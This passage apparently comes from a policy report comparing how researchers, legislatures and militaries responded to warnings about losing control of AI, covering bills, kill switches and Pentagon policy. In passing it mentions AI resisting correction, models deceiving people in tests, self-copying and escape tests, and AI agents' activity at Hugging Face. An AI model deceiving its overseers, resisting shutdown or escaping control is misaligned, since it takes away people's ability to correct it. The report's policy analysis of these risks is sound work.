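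The count by Jehn and colleagues most closely matches the subject of the warnings. They grouped works that cite the same sources and removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a patient's illness. The literature grew from around ten works in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most common topic, followed by climate change. Fewer works appeared in 2020, except on pandemics, probably because researchers in such a small field turned to COVID-19.

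A few people wrote a large part of this literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger published the most, and many other leading authors worked at specialist institutes such as those in Oxford and Cambridge. Authors in the United States and Britain produced about 60% of the work. *Futures* and *AI & Society* published more of it than other journals, but neither covered the whole field. The specialists had to create some of their own opportunities to publish. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced a special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic risk, and many of its papers began at a Cambridge conference that the organisers set up with a grant.

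A phrase search misses people who study the same dangers under other names. Nuclear war doesn't appear as a separate group in this literature, though scholars have written about it since the 1940s. The search may therefore undercount work in international relations in particular.

### How well AI experts know the argument

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking how familiar they were with basic ideas from AI safety and, for comparison, with ordinary ideas from machine learning. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference.

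| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| The alignment problem: getting AI to pursue what people value | 33% |
| Markov random fields, a way to model how uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation: choosing the model with the smallest error on its training data | 43% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
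| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of different goals to require the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |

According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. That is still low for an idea central to the argument that an AI would resist correction. However, 43% of the experts barely knew the name of a standard idea in their own field, and some may have understood the safety ideas without knowing the terms.

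Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the link between familiarity and concern was weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with believing that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of this link may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms because they were already worried enough to work on the problem.

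Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on AI alignment, Bill Joy's article from 2000, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI misuse. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people reached this part of the study, roughly 22 for each passage, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The result still suggests that a short explanation would not have won over most sceptics.

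Only 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. Of these, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Why some disciplines moved sooner

Philosophers could start work on catastrophic AI risk early because they accept a good argument as a contribution, even if nobody can test it. Machine-learning conferences mostly reward experiments and proofs, so the subject grew there once researchers could measure failures in actual models. Economists could model the trade-off between AI's benefits and its risks as soon as somebody supplied a probability of catastrophe. Political scientists waited until governments started competing over AI.

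Catastrophic AI risk also crosses disciplinary boundaries. A paper on losing control of superintelligence may need a forecast of technical progress, a theory of how machines acquire goals, and a judgment about the value of future lives. Few reviewers could assess all three, and a journal editor could reasonably think the paper belonged elsewhere.

Many of those who gave the warnings didn't submit their work to journals. Chalmers noted in 2010 that most discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that building a separate intellectual world let these researchers avoid academia's problems but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. It also meant that an ordinary professor could work for years without coming across their arguments. It is hard to establish now whether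 they avoided journals by choice or because they expected rejection.

### Career fears or honest disagreement

Narrow mandates do not explain this record well. Bostrom, Chalmers and Jones needed no one's permission to write about superintelligence, and the journal *Futures* had published on it by 2003. The remaining explanations are that academics feared for their careers or sincerely thought the danger was remote.

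The AAAI panel is good evidence that AI researchers' doubts about the risk were sincere. Its members were eminent, and their own association had asked them to discuss loss of control, so admitting some concern was unlikely to end their careers. They may have wanted to protect the reputation of AI research from alarming stories. But Selman's account suggests that their doubts were real, because opinion shifted when machines began to see and hear, and that progress would not obviously have made researchers more willing to admit fears they had been hiding.

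Field's survey collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to hide their worries. Even so, academics averaged 3.27 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. The 2022 survey of language researchers also found no hidden majority of worried researchers.

Career concerns probably affected what people chose to study more than what they were willing to say. The shortage of publishable results on AI risk before 2016 would have discouraged students from studying it, whether or not they were worried about it, and kept them from learning enough to form a better opinion.

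On balance, the evidence suggests that AI researchers were slow to take catastrophic risk seriously more because they honestly disagreed with the argument for it than because they feared for their careers. Many of them knew that argument only in outline, though, and the median researcher in 2016 thought there was some danger. The case for honest disagreement is weaker for philosophers and economists, because nobody seems to have surveyed their private opinions in those years. Fear for careers would look more important if nearly all the early authors in each discipline turned out to have had tenure.

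## Legislatures

Legislatures can respond at every level, from a mention in a speech to a binding rule. Many of them heard the same warnings from the same people but responded differently, which makes them useful to compare. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed binding rules that covered losing control of AI. The US Congress and the British Parliament had passed none, though both had been examining AI since 2016.

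### What Congress heard from 2016 to 2025

In November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired what was apparently the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. He warned that losing the lead in AI to China or Russia could harm national security. The witnesses included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of AI researchers in 2009, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which was then a year old. Seven weeks earlier the White House had concluded that fears of extinction should have little effect on policy, and senators heard little at the hearing that would make them disagree.

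A Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman in May 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject much harder to ignore. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence from 2015 in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

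Blumenthal had reinterpreted a warning about extinction as one about a problem senators already knew. Altman was clearer about remedies. He asked for an agency to license the most capable models, tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits, none of which Congress enacted.

That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, including one in December on "doomsday scenarios". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a serious mistake, and they objected to it at the time. However, the written statements are public, and they show that senators received the core argument.

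Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, said that existing AI could not wipe out humanity, but that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to control its goals. MIRI wanted an office with the power to license frontier AI, a register of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would not build such systems until scientists agreed it was safe. Bourgon also pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of safety tests but didn't clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

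In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023), a sceptic at the same forum, thought that phrases like "God-like AI" polarised the debate. She doubted that a scientific panel like the one on climate change would help, because there was too little research for its members to agree on. She proposed instead an institute to watch for general AI, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. A witness who expected extinction and a sceptic therefore both wanted somebody to look out for dangerous AI, and Congress could have created such a body without deciding which of them was right.

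In May 2024, Schumer's group published a roadmap that encouraged the "relevant committees" to define general AI and assess how likely and how dangerous it was. The group thus returned these questions to committees that had not answered them before.

The Commerce Department, rather than Congress, created a standing US body on AI safety, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In early 2026, senators from both parties were still trying to give it a basis in law (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Without a statute, it is fairly easy for a president to close the center or change its purpose.

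The mood had changed by May 2025, when Altman testified again. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards on its own, and that Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation". Four months later, Cruz proposed a "light-touch" law that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from some federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

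### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026 a House subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Representative Dave Min's office, describes a discussion of energy use, fake pornography, the war with Iran and chatbots handling government data. One member worried that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force, and another asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a think tank founder, said he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put basic safeguards in place.

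This was still only an inquiry, and Congress had already got that far ten years earlier. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September, many more members wanted a binding rule, but they disagreed about what it should be.

The narrowest proposal came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Their bill would require developers to build a "kill switch" that lets a person shut down an AI system. This addresses loss of control directly, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the switch reaches every copy of the system. Neither is certain. OpenAI reportedly took days to discover what its agents were doing at Hugging Face.

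Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The ban also covers AI that shows warning signs such as the ability to deceive people. Some existing models have shown this ability in tests, so courts might have to decide whether those models are illegal. Casar acknowledged that some people opposed a pause without an international agreement, which the bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek.

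Cruz had also changed his position. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on television that week he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". He was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold's sources thought their bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators, probably of the same bill. It would give companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

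### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

| Proposal | Effect if adopted | Position after the elections |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran | Developers must build in a kill switch | Waiting in committee |
| Sanders–Casar | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Sanders still seeking support |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune | Federal safeguards against serious AI risks | Not passed |
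| Special committee on AI | One panel with AI as its continuing job | Undecided |

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will gain the power to force witnesses to testify. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised, including ones into AI companies, chips, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House.

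Passing a law will still be hard. In November Senator John Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Donald Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

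AI even became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, Schumer's challenger, complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier". His proposals include compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create, and a ban on AI that improves itself in ways that could escape human control (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson replied that the senator had been preparing an AI agenda for months. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the House, Moran and two Democrats began forming a group of members to work on AI safety.

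### How committee jurisdiction works in practice

A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full chamber votes on it, and each committee has its own subjects. AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, according to Van Hollen's plan. A Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman in 2023. At the Banking Committee's AI hearing in June 2026, the committee's senior Democrat focused on economic risks and on advanced chips reaching China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). The Commerce Committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers. Hawley planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack through a subcommittee on disaster management, LaCasse notes. Each of these panels covered some part of AI, but none had loss of control as its main responsibility.

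Sharing a subject also gives more people the power to stop a bill. Suppose a House bill needs the approval of four committees and each is 70% likely to give it. The chance that all four approve is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. (Committees influence one another and the Speaker can hurry them, so the real odds may be better.)

A chamber could concentrate the work in a select committee, which it creates for a single subject. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the leaders of both parties to establish one from the start of the new Congress (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján made a similar request later in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Lieu proposed the idea privately to House Democratic leaders.

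Solender found that some House members privately disliked the proposal because the panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. The senior Democrat on one committee supported it because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI. Committee members want to keep authority over a subject because it brings attention and influence over bills, but they are happy for somebody else to provide the expertise because it takes up staff time. A committee may therefore defend its authority over AI without doing much to understand it.

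Congress faced a similar situation with climate change. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming in 2007, John Dingell, whose committee wrote energy law, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The select committee could hold hearings but could not write bills, and it closed when Republicans took over the House in 2011. An AI committee with the same powers would give Congress a standing body on the subject but would not make a binding rule much more likely.

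Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin prefers an older model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 with members from both chambers. That committee could write legislation, but critics thought it had become too supportive of nuclear power to oversee it properly, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A single powerful AI committee could likewise become too supportive of the AI industry, especially since the industry would know exactly whom to lobby.

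Van Hollen also wants a joint committee, but he would strengthen the existing committees too and revive Congress's own expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment. Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates that a select committee could "complement" the others (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Such assurances make a new committee easier to create, but they may leave it without the power to write bills.

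### The states that legislated first

California and New York acted without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below human extinction, but the definition covers harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies with the heaviest duties, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

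New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. One difference is that New York gives developers just 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law's main duties begin in January 2027.

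Congress could still replace these laws. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

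A federal law that overrode state AI laws could be stronger than they are. The Senate draft from September would let the federal government block an unsafe model, and neither state law includes such a power. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then passed something weaker, it would remove some of the few binding rules that exist.

### Britain's early reports and missing bill

British parliamentarians started earlier and studied AI more carefully. The House of Commons science committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016, a month before Cruz's hearing. The committee thought it was too soon for general regulation, but wanted the ethical, legal and social questions examined immediately, and proposed a standing commission on AI. Its main concerns were jobs, biased decisions, privacy and who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. The government later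 created an advisory centre on data ethics, whose first two reviews were about biased algorithms and the targeting of people online.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee under Lord Clement-Jones produced a report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee thought that films and newspapers gave people a misleading picture of AI as a murderous robot, and it advised against a general AI law. Yet one of the five principles it suggested was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The committee saw a reason for concern but did not treat loss of control as likely.

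After ChatGPT, British parliamentary committees still disagreed about how serious the danger was. In August 2023 the Commons science committee listed 12 challenges that AI posed for governments, the last of which was "existential". Six months later the Lords communications committee published its report. *Large language models and generative AI* called fears about human extinction exaggerated, and judged an existential catastrophe almost certain not to happen within three years and very unlikely within ten. The committee's members found the case for near-term danger unconvincing, and neither pressure from voters nor ignorance easily explains this, because they don't face elections and had heard evidence from many experts.

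In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek suitable legislation on the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for an AI bill. By then more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk.

The main obstacle is that committees can recommend a bill but can't make the government introduce one. Ministers control most of the debating time for legislation in the Commons, and a bill from an ordinary member seldom becomes law without their help. Parliament can therefore spend ten years on inquiries without producing a binding rule.

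### The European Parliament and Canada

The European Parliament came close to discussing human extinction as early as 2016. In a draft report on robotics, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to control it and ensure "the survival of the species". In February 2017, Parliament adopted the resolution without the words about control and survival, stating only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

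The European Parliament's resolution on robots asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for legislation, because Parliament can't formally propose laws itself. The public argument was mostly about Parliament's suggestion to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, rather than catastrophic risk. Many researchers objected that this status could help manufacturers escape responsibility.

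The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, set strict rules for uses such as hiring software, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating. In April 2023, a group of the members of Parliament working on the Act promised rules for very powerful AI in response to the open letter that called for a pause. That June, Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

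France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation in November 2023. France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect. The final law kept the binding duties but reserved the strictest for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law's introductory text mentions control problems and models that copy themselves, and a 2025 code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to start a year later.

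Canada also had a suitable bill when ChatGPT appeared. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, and in 2023 it proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Yoshua Bengio urged the House of Commons industry committee to move quickly. But the act was part of a larger bill that also contained a new privacy law, and the committee was still working through it when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which killed the bill. There was no such bill to amend at later hearings, including the one at which David Krueger testified.

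### Which explanation fits the differences

Trusted messengers don't explain the differences between these legislatures very well, because the legislatures often heard from the same people. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei all testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, and Bengio then gave a similar warning in Canada. Neither country passed a law. Prominent warnings did affect timing, as the European response to the pause letter and the rush of American proposals in September 2026 suggest.

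Lobbying was probably not the main reason for delay, since California, where many leading AI companies are based, legislated well before Congress. Industry pressure is easier to see in the content of the laws, because both California and New York dropped their strongest provisions. Still, Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," according to Newsweek.

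One small piece of evidence about donations comes from *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), which describes an AI program that a staff member built for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. After Coxon resigned, the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and advised Jeffries not to echo the warning because Anthropic had given money to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he didn't know about the program and never used its material. He publicly called on lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). The program's advice shows that the conflict of interest was easy to spot, but not that it influenced anyone.

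Elections help to explain which parts of AI Congress addressed. Solender reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of planning wider AI rules. Data centres can raise electricity bills, which voters notice at once. More than half of voters in the midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't measure how many were worried about losing control of AI. Electoral pressure can't explain what happened in Europe, where the Act passed before AI was a major election issue. It also doesn't easily explain Cruz's change of position, which came four years before he next had to face Texas voters.

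The best explanation is a version of the mandate argument, based more on control of the agenda than on permission to discuss AI. All of these legislatures were free to regulate it. The European Union already had a bill under consideration when the warnings became prominent, so negotiators only had to add a chapter. In California, one determined senator could introduce a bill, lose, and try again a year later. British committees could not introduce bills, and in Washington responsibility for AI was divided among committees whose leaders had other priorities. Canada is a partial exception because it had a bill that failed, though for reasons that had little to do with AI.

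The comparison covers only six legislatures, and the European Union regulates technology more readily than the United States in any case, as it did with privacy. Differences in procedure also explain little about the years before 2023, when none of the six had a binding rule on catastrophic AI risk and most of their members had probably never heard the argument for one.

What Congress does in 2027 will test whether control of the agenda was the main obstacle. If it was, a new majority whose leaders have promised to put AI first should bring a safety bill to a vote within months, even if a filibuster or veto then stops it. If electoral incentives matter more, the first AI law will probably be about data centres.

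## Militaries and defence ministries

Military planners should have found it easier than legislators did to take a remote catastrophe seriously, because they had spent decades preparing for a nuclear war that never came. Britain's defence ministry regularly publishes a study of the world about 30 years ahead, while the country's 2019 national risk assessment covered only the next two years. The US Defense Department also had plenty of money, and its research agency had funded work on AI since the 1960s.

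Officers also knew that a weapon can harm the side that owns it. American nuclear warheads have carried coded locks since the 1960s, so that nobody can use them without permission. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

An officer could still argue that preventing a loss of control of AI was somebody else's job. Armed forces exist mainly to deal with enemies, and in the core argument no enemy directs the AI system. The system would probably start out in a civilian company's data centre, where soldiers have no authority in peacetime. But armed forces also help with floods and epidemics, which involve no enemy.

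### The directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, one of the first national policies on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It was meant to make accidental attacks rarer and less harmful. The directive mentioned losing control of a weapon, but this referred to a hacker or an enemy taking the weapon over, not to a machine pursuing its own goals.

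The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but kept the same basic approach. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to steer the weapon. Someone can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate alone. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before anyone uses it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but since the 2026 defence act the department must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

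The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was a binding rule about keeping people in charge of machines, and it came almost 13 years before California's SB 53. However, it covers only weapon systems, so it wouldn't require anyone to review a general-purpose model that escapes from a company's test or gives bad advice to a general.

### What JASON told the Pentagon

The Pentagon did ask directly about general AI, in a study it commissioned from JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. It received their report in January 2017.

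JASON thought the public had confused two meanings of "autonomy": the freedom to choose one's own goals, and the ability to follow complicated rules automatically. Existing weapons had only the second, and JASON considered them "not even a small step" towards the first, according to Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017). Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that JASON cited Elon Musk's warnings as an example of fears not always based on fact. JASON traced such fears to "dire predictions about one small area of research", meaning general AI. JASON's scientists advised the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* to keep its spending on general AI "modest", because the area was not advancing quickly, and to invest in AI that helps people do their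 jobs.

Militaries and defence ministries were much more worried about reliability than about catastrophic risk. Neural networks were so intricate that engineers had little sense of how they might fail, and ordinary methods of checking software might not work on them. JASON called this a potential roadblock to using AI in lethal systems.

Part of the argument for catastrophic risk also starts from the fact that people can't check what a trained system will do. But JASON expected unreliability to keep the military from using such systems, whereas the people warning of catastrophe feared that somebody would use them anyway.

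JASON's scepticism was reasonable in 2017. Max Tegmark, who had been warning about AI since 2014, told Motherboard he agreed that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term and thought a treaty on autonomous weapons was more pressing. JASON acknowledged that it had heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics. Advice to spend little on a field because it is moving slowly is sound only until the field speeds up. JASON did tell the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable staff to track the fastest-moving areas of AI, and such a group could have noticed when progress sped up.

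### Falling behind China

By April 2018 the Pentagon was using or developing AI for tasks including intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and self-driving vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Algorithms were already helping to identify targets in Iraq and Syria.

In 2017 China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, which gave American officials a more familiar worry than catastrophic risk. In May 2018, ExecutiveGov reported, Defense Secretary James Mattis asked the White House for a presidential commission to help make the United States a leader in AI. Later that year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

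The commissioners knew about the warnings. One commissioner, Eric Horvitz, had chaired the sceptical panel of AI researchers in 2009, and another, Jason Matheny, had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007. But according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, Congress had asked them how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. They answered in March 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China (The Washington Times (2021)).

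NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had chapters on the risks of autonomous weapons and on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems, which is largely the reliability problem JASON had described. The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted the United States to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. None of the final report's 16 chapters was mainly about losing control of general AI.

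In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on, since neither government had much reason to want a machine to make that decision. Still, it shows that two rival nuclear powers can agree to a limit on AI when both can see how an AI failure would hurt them.

Other countries' public documents follow much the same pattern. NATO's 2021 AI strategy requires that AI be reliable and that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy combined faster adoption with promises of safe and responsible use. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare", and in 2021 the Chinese government urged other countries to keep AI weapons under human control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), a study partly funded by the Dutch defence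 ministry, is an exception because it considered superintelligence as well as narrower AI. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, who wrote it, stressed that the views were their own. Secret planning in any of these countries might be quite different.

### Congress orders a committee on general AI

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon (Rounds, 2025). Congress included a version in the annual defence act that became law that December, but gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a panel of "top brass". The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the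 second-ranking officers of most of the armed services.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee six tasks. One is to write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" general AI. Another is to forecast which technologies could lead there. Two are wholly about what America's adversaries might do with AI. The task that addresses control is to write a strategy for adopting advanced AI, which must cover whether people can override the AI and how it would affect commanders. None of the tasks specifically covers what the armed forces would do if an AI system escaped from its developer.

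On paper this is a standing body with a clear mandate for general AI. In practice it is closer to an inquiry, because it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and will expire at the end of that year. Congress also gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues note that it need meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before reporting. Its busy members may also hand the work to subordinates with less authority. The Pentagon was supposed to set the committee up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June nothing public showed whether it had. (The law doesn't require an announcement.)

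Some in Congress wanted the Pentagon to do more. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a former Army special forces officer, proposed changes to the next defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). The amendment would have the Pentagon hold war games about crises that general AI might cause, plan its response with developers and data-centre operators, and teach every general and admiral about the difficulty of controlling AI. It would also create a unit to monitor China's progress and a programme to counter its military AI. Finally, it would call for an assessment of whether the Pentagon should build general AI itself in a secure project, which could create the same risk of losing control that officers would be taught about.

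### "Speed wins"

Three weeks after the defence act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department. Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" should be removed.

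Hegseth also told staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". If he meant the alignment of AI with human intentions, the Pentagon had considered the central problem in AI safety and decided to accept it. But managers often use "alignment" to mean agreement, so he may have meant only that offices could act before they all agreed. Basumallik and colleagues read the line as a sign that the department valued speed above safety, which seems fair under either meaning, given the rest of the memo.

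Congress had set a much slower timetable for testing. The same defence act gives the department until June 2027 to develop a standard way to assess AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones it uses. Under Hegseth's schedule, a model released in February 2026 could be in service by March, nearly two years before the 2028 deadline.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that frontier AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic disputes parts of his version of the talks.

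The Pentagon called Anthropic's terms an infringement on the military's authority. When talks failed, it declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial news service, explains that the department had made two such designations under different laws. A judge in California struck one down on 27 August, but the other was still in force in September while a Washington appeals court considered it. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

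Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, which JASON had warned the Pentagon about nine years earlier. Officials could have answered that their own directive already required testing and senior approval for such weapons, but they argued mainly about who had the right to decide. That argument is reasonable, since few people would want a private company to run defence policy. DefenseScoop reported Michael's view that existing law would govern the military's use of AI and that suppliers could not set their own rules.

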